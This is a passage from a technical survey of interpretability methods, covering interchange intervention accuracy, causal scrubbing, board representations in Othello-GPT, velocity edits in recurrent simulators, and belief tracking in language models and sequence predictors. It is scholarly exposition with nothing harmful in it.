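|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 12/64 ≈ 0.19 |
| Average over inputs, for the worst value copied into B | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
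| Worst single case | 1 |

Copying the value 0.06 gives the worst result. At the lower threshold, the model then predicts that the machine will run, but the device still stops it on three of the four pairs of readings.

IIA is 1 minus the average error in the first row. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, it is a special case of approximate abstraction that compares only outputs, counts each comparison as right or wrong, and averages the results. It is therefore more lenient than Beckers and colleagues' measures, which all include a worst case over interventions.

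### Pairs that need no change

The average also depends on how many of the tested swaps should change the answer. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs, and on 900 of them the high-level model predicts the same output with or without the swap. A subspace that has no effect on the network's output scores 0.90. If another subspace scores 0.95 and makes no mistakes on those 900 pairs, it succeeds on 50 of the 100 pairs where the swap should change the output.

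The score alone does not settle this. The subspace could also succeed on all 100 informative pairs and disturb the answer on 50 of the others. A report that gives both numbers would separate a variable with too little influence from an intervention that damages something else. If only the total is available, one can ask how much of the gap between doing nothing and a perfect score it closes:

(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

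Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be rescaled as (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline). An IIA of 0.95 with a baseline of 0.90 then becomes 0.5. The half-wired device also scores about 0.5, since its IIA is 0.81 and its baseline is 0.625. For the trained equality networks, the baseline is 0.5, so the brute-force IIA of 0.60 becomes 0.2, and the IIA of 0.97 from DAS with two dimensions per variable becomes 0.94.

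In the transfers from months to addition in Llama, an intervention that had no effect would rarely produce the predicted number, because ordinary sums range from 2 to 200. A 60% success rate there is therefore more impressive than 81% for the half-wired device.

### Sorting inputs by where the model holds

An intermediate score could mean that a match fails at random, or that it holds perfectly on one group of inputs and breaks down on another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to tell these apart. They demonstrate it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, which they trained to compute

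o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3,

where o1, o2 and o3 each record whether two symbols in the input match or differ. The model reached 99.7% accuracy.

The researchers first discarded inputs that the model got wrong, so that its mistakes would not count against the interpretation. They then used DAS to align a high-level variable, the answer o5, with a subspace in layer 7, which gave an IIA of about 0.78. Next, they linked two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted output, and searched for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

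In most of the well-matched group, "o1 and o2" was false. The formula then reduces to o5 = o3, so a subspace that holds only o3 would pass for the full answer. A short calculation supports this reading. Such a subspace fails when o3 is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "o1 and o2". If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, the probability of this is

1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) ≈ 0.19,

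which gives an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. The score came from a good match to the wrong variable.

The researchers then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a separate variable. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect match for it at another position. They repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker match and found o1.

Li and colleagues also report high agreement in the second group, where "o1 and o2" is true. The answer in that group is always true, so no swap within it should change the answer, and a swap that had no effect would score perfectly. Only the failures of swaps between the groups are informative. High agreement within the first group is also partly guaranteed, because the search selects for it. The classifier partly guards against this. It predicted the groups of unseen inputs from either the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 or features of the model's internal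 state, which suggests that the boundary between the groups is real.

### Guarantees for tests that follow the failures

Researchers who see a few swaps fail will naturally test more of the same kind. This helps them understand the failures but makes the average score hard to interpret. The average may fall because they chose swaps that were likely to fail, or rise because they stopped testing after a run of successes.

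Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks evaluators to state in advance which inputs and interventions a score covers and how likely each one is. For example, a test that swaps each high-level variable with probability 0.5 disrupts the model much more than one that swaps each with probability 0.1, so the two scores measure different things.

With those distributions stated, a standard inequality gives the number of random tests, n, needed to estimate the score to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

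n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 0.05 requires 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. These figures assume that the evaluator fixes the number of tests beforehand. A wider margin remains valid even if the evaluator checks the result after every test and stops at any point. After 1,000 tests, this margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 when the number is fixed. Asiaee also uses a method that requires fewer tests when the results vary little. In his experiments, it reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

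To search for failures, the evaluator draws some tests from the original distribution and some from a distribution that favors suspicious cases, then reweights the results. Suppose a suspicious kind of swap makes up 1% of the original distribution. If the evaluator devotes half the tests to it and draws the other half from the original distribution, that kind makes up 50.5% of the tests. Each of its results therefore gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other result gets a weight of 2. The weighted average still estimates the original score, even though the evaluator has seen many more failures.

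Such a guarantee applies to the average. If one pair in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always fails, the score drops by only 0.0001, and a certificate for an IIA above 0.99 would still be correct. The guarantee also doesn't correct for a poorly chosen distribution, such as one in which most swaps should leave the output unchanged.

### What a check of outputs leaves out

Even a perfect IIA on every possible pair would leave part of a high-level model untested. Suppose the wired sensor device also logs the probability of a fault. In the high-level model, the log copies its value from P, but the device computes it directly from the two readings. When an experimenter replaces 0.06 in B with 0.5, the action changes as predicted, but the log still shows 0.06. Swapping the log's own value does not affect the action, as the model also predicts. Every swap therefore passes, even though the model is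 wrong about where the log gets its value. Exact transformation would expose the mistake because it compares all the variables.

Chang and colleagues therefore treat high IIA as support for a correspondence on the tested pairs, not as proof of an exact or constructive abstraction. Since IIA uses only the high-level model's answer after a swap, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, dispense with the rest of the model. For a multiple-choice question, where the variable is the position of the correct option, they list the option labels and specify that a swap should carry over the correct option's position from the source input. On a standard benchmark, the subspaces they found this way were about as good as those trained with a complete high-level algorithm. The score is therefore no reason to prefer that algorithm to another that gives the same answers under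 the same swaps.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing internal values in ways that should not affect the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. The method starts from a base input and replaces the values passed along every connection. If the hypothesis assigns a variable to some part of the network, the replacement comes from a random input on which that variable has the same value as on the base input. If the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input.

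In the hand-built equality network, scrubbing might replace the values of h1 and h2 for the first pair (1, 0) with those for (0, 1). Both pairs are mismatched, so B1 stays at 0 and the answer should not change, and it doesn't. In the unwired sensor device, the hypothesis is that the readings affect the action only through B, so the switch's direct access to the readings should not matter. Scrubbing would therefore feed the switch random readings, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 62.5%.

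Because scrubbing replaces values everywhere at once, it tests claims about which connections matter. But it also checks only the final output, so it would miss the mistake about the log. Geiger and colleagues add that scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model and uses it only to select the replacements. It can show that states the model treats as the same are interchangeable, but not that changing a variable's value has the predicted effect. It also accepts some empty hypotheses. If a hypothesis says that every stage of the network holds the entire input, the only permitted replacement is an identical input, so any network passes.

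To check the intermediate steps, a researcher has to read the other variables after each swap and compare their values with the model's. This requires a rule, which IIA does not need, for decoding every variable, even from states that no ordinary input produces.

### How much error a claim can bear

In the definition of Geiger and colleagues, the researcher chooses the cutoff, and a suitable choice depends on the use. An average may be enough to predict what a network usually does. But an operator who plans to prevent accidents by overwriting the sensor device's register needs to know that the overwriting works at both thresholds, which an IIA of 0.81 does not establish.

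The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If failures are scattered and no comparably simple model removes them, they can reasonably be treated as noise in a system that roughly implements the model. If they all occur under an identifiable condition, a more accurate claim should replace the original. In the logic task, 22% of swaps failed, mostly because the subspace held o3 instead of o5, and no choice of cutoff would have revealed that.

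The two steps in Llama's calendar arithmetic, adding the numbers and converting the sum into a month, should be assessed separately. Llama answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of them when it is larger. Feucht and colleagues also transferred states from questions that Llama had answered wrongly, and 63% of these transfers still produced the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". So Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month. The evidence supports a model in which layer 18 computes the sum, but a model that also converts every sum correctly would mispredict Llama's answers to nearly half the questions that go past December.

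## World states in an Othello model and a simulator of moving objects

The starting month and the sum in Llama's calendar arithmetic matter only until the model answers. A board position or an object's velocity lasts longer and changes in response to events, so a system that tracks it has to represent it correctly at each moment and also update it correctly.

### A board inferred from lists of moves

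In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then change color, so a move can affect squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers, with 512 activations per move in each. It received only lists of squares such as "E3", with no board, colors or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization cannot explain this,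 because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time.

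The researchers then edited the board by picking a square and adjusting the activations for the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment in each layer up to the last and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board has five legal moves, the network's five most probable predictions should be those moves. Each illegal move among the five counts as two errors, because a legal move is also missing.

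Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position because they still fit the original board. Editing reduced the average to 0.12. The method worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which suggests that the network works out legal moves from the individual squares instead of recalling familiar positions.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler linear representation, in which discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, while probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

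The two results are compatible. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the direction that indicates black after one move indicates white after the next. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot follow the change, but a nonlinear probe can combine the mine/yours label with whose turn it is. The first linear probes therefore failed because of the labels the researchers chose.

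The new labels also allowed a simpler edit. If x is the list of activations in a layer and w is the probe's direction for the desired label, the edit replaces x with

x + cw,

where c sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues added the direction in every layer.

| Edit | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change one square, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
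| Flip a disc, added direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square, added direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network probably doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule might be enough. But editing the board representation worked in these positions too, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may make a rough prediction first and refine it with the board later.

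Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network computes moves from the state of the board. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, mostly about the state of particular squares. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a row of discs along one diagonal.

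The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For moves to squares outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of those where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the probability of most moves did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

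### Adding a direction and swapping a value

An interchange intervention on the square C4 would replace the activations along C4's directions with their values from a source game. Adding a direction uses no source game and shifts the activations by a fixed amount, whatever they were before.

Suppose the network indicates "yours" for C4 with values near −2 on some axis and "mine" with values near 2. Adding 4 to −2 gives a normal value for "mine", but adding 4 again gives 6, which may never occur in a real game. Repeating a swap, by contrast, changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues require that a second setting override the first. Adding a direction fails this requirement, so it is not an intervention on a variable in their sense.

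The edits also have to cover several layers. When Li and colleagues edited one layer, their probe showed the original disc again in the next layer. The change persisted only after they edited later layers too. Nanda and colleagues also found that editing too few layers has little effect. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers can still use the information earlier layers added about a square. They can also use the activations for earlier moves, which Li and colleagues did not edit.

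Editing several layers together can be legitimate. In the hand-built equality network, one variable corresponded to two units, and an intervention had to set both. The copies of a square's label in different layers could likewise form a group. But the matching test would then swap the whole group, taking every layer's value from the same source game. Pushing each layer toward the desired label instead could succeed even if the network normally uses only some of the copies.

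Adding the directions shows that they can be used to control the network. This is a demanding test because, to predict the right moves after an edit, the network has to combine the new label with the rest of the board according to the rules of Othello. A successful interchange intervention would also show that the values the network computes in ordinary games are enough to produce this effect.

### One board for several games

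Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and showed that the decodable board is not specific to one network. The models learned very similar board features, which they matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labeled examples.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each network on games from two sets of rules, without labels showing which rules a game followed. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and players can move to any square next to one of their own discs.

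The researchers used probes trained on one game to edit positions in the other, adding directions in all eight layers. These edits worked nearly as well as those made with the game's own probes. This is surprising for standard Othello and DelFlank, because their directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

This suggests that the two games share one representation of the board, but a strong edit can succeed even if its direction is slightly wrong. At a similarity of 0.67, two-thirds of the edit is still in the right direction. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that editing every layer may be excessive.

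Their experiment with a scrambled vocabulary is more convincing. A variant called Iago keeps the rules of standard Othello but gives each square another square's name. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

The researchers then fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers. They ran the network on a standard game and applied this rotation in a single layer. When they applied it in any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The rotation works as an alignment map between the two versions, and the later layers run normally after it, so this test doesn't need repeated interventions.

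Many sequences of moves are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The best prediction then combines the legal moves on both boards, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced the distinction between the games to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5, which responds to the squares where the two boards differ. Without an edit, standard Othello's moves received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Steering the circuit toward standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering it toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A high-level model of this network therefore needs a variable for the game as well as the board.

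With DelFlank, the network seems to stop representing one of the boards. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal under the standard rules for more than about 12 moves. When Chawla and colleagues tested longer sequences that were legal in both games, a layer-5 probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the standard board. They trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between training runs.

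Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure within the board. With 64 squares and three labels, a linear probe has 192 separate directions. Their probe instead learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It turns the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination as

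score = rᵀBf.

This probe was 99% accurate with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. A standard compression of the linear probe to the same size was only 85% accurate. The vectors also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it.

Edits made with this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, which made success more likely. Edits with the ordinary linear probe also worked, so the results can't show that the network itself separates squares from labels, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

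### Conditions for a learned world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li and colleagues propose a general definition that fits these experiments. Let w be the state of the world, x the input it produces, and h(x) the network's internal state. The network contains a world model if a function g reads a simplified description of the world, φ(w), off the internal state:

g(h(x)) = φ(w).

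In Othello, w is the game in progress, x is the list of moves, and φ(w) is the board.

Without further conditions, this would be trivial, because one could pick any g and define φ as whatever it returns. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g and descriptions that a person can understand for φ.

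The condition that the model be "learned" excludes anything an equally simple function could read off the input. Only part of the Othello board state meets this condition. A square is occupied once someone has played there, so a linear function of the moves can identify the empty squares, but not who owns the discs on the others. By this standard, Othello-GPT has learned who owns each disc, but its information about which squares are empty does not count as learned.

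Li and colleagues also give an example from physics. A short series of measurements of one quantity often contains enough information to reconstruct the full state of a moving system. A network that appears to have computed that state may only have stored its recent inputs.

A world model also counts as "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output. If a network's task is to report whether a review is positive, finding that information inside it is unsurprising. Othello-GPT's board representation seems to meet this condition, because different boards can have exactly the same legal moves.

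Finally, a world model is "causal" if some function of the description alone gives the same output as the rest of the network, or matches one aspect of that output. For Othello-GPT, that function would be the rules for legal moves. Li and colleagues recommend checking this on internal states that no input produces, such as those created by the Othello edits. They also allow for local world models, which hold only for some inputs. The mixed network's DelFlank board is an example.

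These conditions concern a single moment. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could satisfy every condition without being able to update its model.

### Updating the state and then reading it

Suppose a system has internal state m and receives an observation o, which could be a move or a sensor reading. The function f gives its next internal state. As before, τ reads the high-level value off the internal state, and F is the world model's own update rule. A state variable should satisfy

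τ(f(m, o)) = F(τ(m), o).

Updating the internal state and then reading it must give the same result as reading it and then updating the world model. This applies the comparison of two routes from exact transformation to a single time step. For example, if a register holds a fault probability of 0.8 and the next sensor reading is 0, both routes should give 0.5.

So two internal states with the same reading must still have the same reading after the same observation. This excludes variables that leave out something the update needs. Two balls can be in the same place but moving in different directions, so no rule can compute a ball's next position from its position alone. Position and velocity together are enough for a ball moving freely. Similarly, the state of a single Othello square isn't enough, because whether a distant move flips its disc depends on other squares, but the state of the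 whole board is. With the labels "mine" and "yours", F has to place the new disc, flip the trapped ones, and then swap every label for the other player's turn, unless that player has to pass.

In ordinary runs, the condition requires little beyond accurate reading. If τ returns the correct board after every move, both sides of the equation equal that board. Even a program that stored the complete list of moves and recomputed the board each time would pass. The condition is harder to meet when an experimenter edits m so that the reading no longer matches the move history, because the system must then carry the edited value forward.

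The Othello edits do not test this, since the experiments measure only their effect on the next prediction. There is also reason to doubt that Othello-GPT would pass. A transformer processes each new move using its activations for earlier moves, but it doesn't feed the finished board from its last layer into its first. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would require one layer per move, but a game can have 60 moves and the network has eight layers.

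They nevertheless found a direction that indicates which discs the latest move flipped, which a step-by-step update would need. They subtracted this direction for one disc and compared the network's predictions with the board on which that disc had not flipped. The subtraction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network represents which discs flipped and uses that information, though not necessarily to compute the next board from the previous one. A direct test would edit the network's representation of the board after one move, give the network another move, and check whether its representation of the next board includes the edit.

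### A velocity edit in a recurrent simulator

A recurrent network is easier to test because it passes one internal state from each step to the next. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained such networks, each with an internal state of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square box. The networks receive noisy positions and velocities among their inputs and predict positions and velocities, so finding velocity in the internal state would be unsurprising. The test is whether a network carries an edited velocity forward to later steps.

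In the main experiment, the network observes frames 0 to 4 and frame 7, and then predicts 12 more steps without any observations. At frame 7, the researchers edit the internal state so that the network should continue as if one disc had a different velocity. They designed the edit as follows:

1. Run the network on 1,024 pairs of histories that are identical except for one velocity component at frame 7.
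2. Record how the internal state differs within each pair, and find the few directions that best summarize these differences.
3. Fit a linear formula that takes the discs' positions and velocities and the desired change, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. For a new case, add the resulting change to the internal state once, and let the network run.

One or two directions did not meet the researchers' criteria, and four was the smallest number tested that did. The scene has four velocity components, two for each disc, but Liu and Chen do not assign meanings to the individual directions.

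They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. Two met the criteria both with and without collisions. In the third, the edit succeeded in 71% of cases without collisions, below the required 80%. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

The directions and formula from frame 7 also worked without changes at frames 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three networks. The formula was fitted only to changes in one velocity component, but it could change both components of a disc's velocity at once, with a typical success rate of 90%.

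Edits to position were less conclusive. The network's predictions passed the basic accuracy check, but they also passed with no edit or a random one, so the check could not show whether the position edit had done anything. This is why the controls in the velocity experiment matter.

### Where the edit goes

In a second study, *Compact but Moving*, the same researchers (Chen and Liu, 2026) followed the velocity edit through the network. They ran the network with and without the edit and compared the internal states at each step. At first, the difference lay entirely within the four chosen directions. The table gives the share of the difference's squared length that lay in each of two subspaces at later steps, as a range over three networks.

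| Subspace | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The original four directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| The four directions carried forward by the network | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

Four directions out of 192 would contain about 2% of a random vector, so the difference leaves the original subspace almost at once.

Some movement is expected, because a change in velocity also changes later positions. The simulator advances 0.25 time units per step, so if a disc moves freely and its velocity changes by 1, its position changes by 0.25 after one step and by 3 after 12. If a network simply stored positions and velocities in the simulator's units, the velocity part would contain 1/(1 + 0.25²), or 94%, of the squared difference after one step, and 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, after 12. Physics alone could therefore explain a low share at the end but not the sudden drop at the start, so the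 network must be changing how it encodes the edit.

To find the second subspace, Chen and Liu calculated how a small change in the internal state at one step affects the state at the next. If the matrix Jₖ describes this effect at step k, and the columns of U are the original directions, then after k steps the directions become

Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀U.

They calculated the matrices from the run without the edit.

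The high percentages for this subspace are partly guaranteed, because in any smooth network a small enough edit that starts in the original subspace ends up almost entirely in the carried-forward one. They show that these edits were small enough for the approximation to work fairly well, but they aren't evidence that the network has a four-dimensional velocity variable.

A second test is more informative about function. At a later step, the researchers took the unedited state, added the difference predicted by the matrices, and let the network continue. They scored how much closer this brought the predictions to those for the changed velocity, with 0 meaning no improvement over the unedited state and 1 meaning as much improvement as the original edit. Across nine networks, each tested with and without collisions, typical scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03. Sixteen of the 18 combinations also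 passed all further checks, which included edits with the opposite sign and edits meant for the wrong disc.

The result also held in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, with six directions instead of four. There, the researchers built the initial edit from the internal state the network reaches when it observes the changed velocity. This tests whether the network carries an edit forward, but not whether researchers could design the edit without that state.

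### Whether a variable that moves is one variable

Whether the velocity satisfies the update condition depends on the choice of τ. If τ reads only the original four directions, the condition fails at the first step, because the disc in the world keeps its new velocity until it hits something, but the reading has lost most of the change.

Another choice for τ is the network's own decoder, which converts all 192 numbers into positions and velocities in the same way at every step. When an edit succeeds, the decoded values approximately follow the path that physics predicts for the new velocity. On this reading, there is one velocity variable throughout, but it has no small, fixed location, and an edit can set a new velocity through the four directions even though the network doesn't store it there.

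To preserve a small location, one could let the reading change from step to step:

τₖ₊₁(f(m, o)) = F(τₖ(m), o).

But if the reading can change in any way, almost any system passes. If f is invertible, one can define the new reading by running the last step backward, applying the old reading, and then applying F. The equation then holds for every such system and every world model, because the reading itself computes the update.

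In Othello-GPT, for example, the location of "black" within the model changes every turn, but this change is harmless because a simple rule always gives the location, based only on whose turn it is.

No one has given a comparably simple rule for the simulator. Chen and Liu's subspace depends on the path of the discs, and finding it requires running the network. The result is nontrivial because the calculation never uses the later states of the edited run. But the method only shows where an edit made at a known time has gone, and can't be used to find the velocity in an internal state whose history is unknown.

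It seems reasonable to count a moving variable as one variable if a single rule finds it in every state, provided that researchers fix the rule before the test and the rule is much simpler than the world model's own update. The decoder meets the first part of this standard, though it needs the whole internal state. Chen and Liu say that their results neither establish nor rule out a smaller state that can update itself without using the rest of the network. One could test a candidate by taking two internal states that have the same reading but differ elsewhere, running both forward with the same inputs, and checking whether their readings still match.

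## Beliefs in language models and sequence predictors

Some tasks require a network to track beliefs as well as facts about the world, such as the state of an Othello board or a disc's velocity. To answer questions about a story, a language model has to work out what each character believes. To predict the next symbol of a random process, a network needs its own belief about the process's hidden state. The main evidence that networks represent characters' beliefs comes from interventions. The best-known evidence that they represent their own beliefs about a hidden state comes from decoding alone, and intervention tests came later.

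### What a story character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It answered about 95% of such questions correctly.

The researchers' high-level model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are "second". It then answers in two steps:

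1. It takes the labels of the character and container in the question, finds the drink stored with the same two labels, and retrieves that drink's own label.
2. It uses this label to find the drink and retrieves the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The network keeps two copies of a label, one beside the stored information and one where that information will be used. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, matches the two copies and brings the stored information to the second location.

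Researchers ran interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories whose questions Llama answered correctly. In one test, Carla comes first in the source story and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the internal state at the last token of the prompt into the base run, where the right answer is "coffee". If that state holds the answer itself, Llama should output "tea". If it holds only the label "first", Llama should output "beer", the first drink in the base story. "Beer" is not the correct answer to either story's question, so carrying over the source's answer could not produce it.

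Llama consistently output "beer" when the swap was in layers 34 to 52. When the swap was after layer 56, it output "tea" in all 80 cases, which suggests a failure rate below about 4% on stories of this kind. The second lookback therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. Swapping only a small subspace of the activations had the same effects. The table gives the layers where each swap worked best.

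| What the researchers swapped | Layers | Llama's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | the other drink in the base story |
| Drinks, from a story with its two sentences reversed | 33–38 | the other drink in the base story |
| Last token | 34–52 | the other drink in the base story |
| Last token | after 56 | the drink in the source story |

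The first row depends on the drinks staying fixed. If they don't, the new labels reach both copies, the copies still match, and the high-level model predicts no change. In that case, the swap did not reliably make Llama produce the other drink, which also fits the high-level model.

### A character who did not see

The prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" if a character neither performed an action nor could observe it. Bob did not see Carla fill the cup, so the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown". In the high-level model, Bob's label is "first" and the cup's is "second", a pair that matches neither drink.

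These questions matter because a system could answer the earlier ones by ignoring the character and reporting what is in the container. In questions with the answer "unknown", Prakash and colleagues replaced the label of the character being asked about with the other character's label. Llama then named a drink, so it uses the character's label. However, their pseudocode has no rule for labels that match neither drink, so it leaves out the step that produces "unknown".

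Other stories add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied the internal states for the visibility sentences from a story where the character could observe the other to one where he could not. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the states for the question and answer instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. A third lookback would explain this, because changing only one of its two copies would stop them from matching. It is less clear what information this lookback retrieves, but the researchers suspect that it is the label of the character being observed.

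In all these stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. A false belief would be a stricter test, because the character would name a different drink from the one in the container. The researchers also ran some tests on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. The label again appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51, and the answer after layer 59. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the stories don't allow all the swaps. Whole-state swaps pointed to the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

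### A predictor's belief about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 and then 1 can be sure that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0 instead, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5. But if it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A good predictor therefore needs a posterior over the hidden states, even when the posterior makes no difference to the next prediction.

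Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this posterior in small transformers. If the row of probabilities η is the current belief and x is the next symbol, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries, so dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

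Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each state produces its own symbol with probability 0.85 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. If the states are equally likely at the start, observing A gives the belief (0.77, 0.11, 0.11) about which state will produce the next symbol. If B comes next, the belief becomes (0.35, 0.55, 0.09). The same symbols in the opposite order give (0.55, 0.35, 0.09), so symbol counts alone don't determine the belief.

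Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern. After training a transformer to predict the next symbol, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief, and recovered the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It appeared in the 80% of the data held out from the regression, and collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within this triangle to build up the belief.

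All of this evidence comes from decoding. For Mess3, it is also weaker than the fractal makes it seem, because the belief can be calculated from the network's output. If p is the probability that the next symbol is A, the probability of A's state is (p − 0.075) / 0.775. A network that predicts well must therefore have nearly the same information just before its output. By the standard that Li and colleagues set for world models, this belief is not "emergent".

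A second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids the problem. It produces two random bits and then their XOR. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from all layers together, but not from the final layer alone. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retains information that is useful only for later predictions.

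A probe's success may also be weak evidence of what a network learned in training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on processes with four hidden states. When the states were easy to tell apart, a linear probe recovered the posterior with an R² of 0.925. But the average distance between the decoded and true probabilities was 0.029, compared with 0.032 for an untrained network and 0.027 for a probe given only the last four symbols.

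### An accurate probe with no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen ran the missing intervention on the Mess3 network itself. They compared three ways of finding the belief: ordinary regression, as in the original study; ridge regression, which penalizes large weights; and DAS, which trains directions on the results of interventions.

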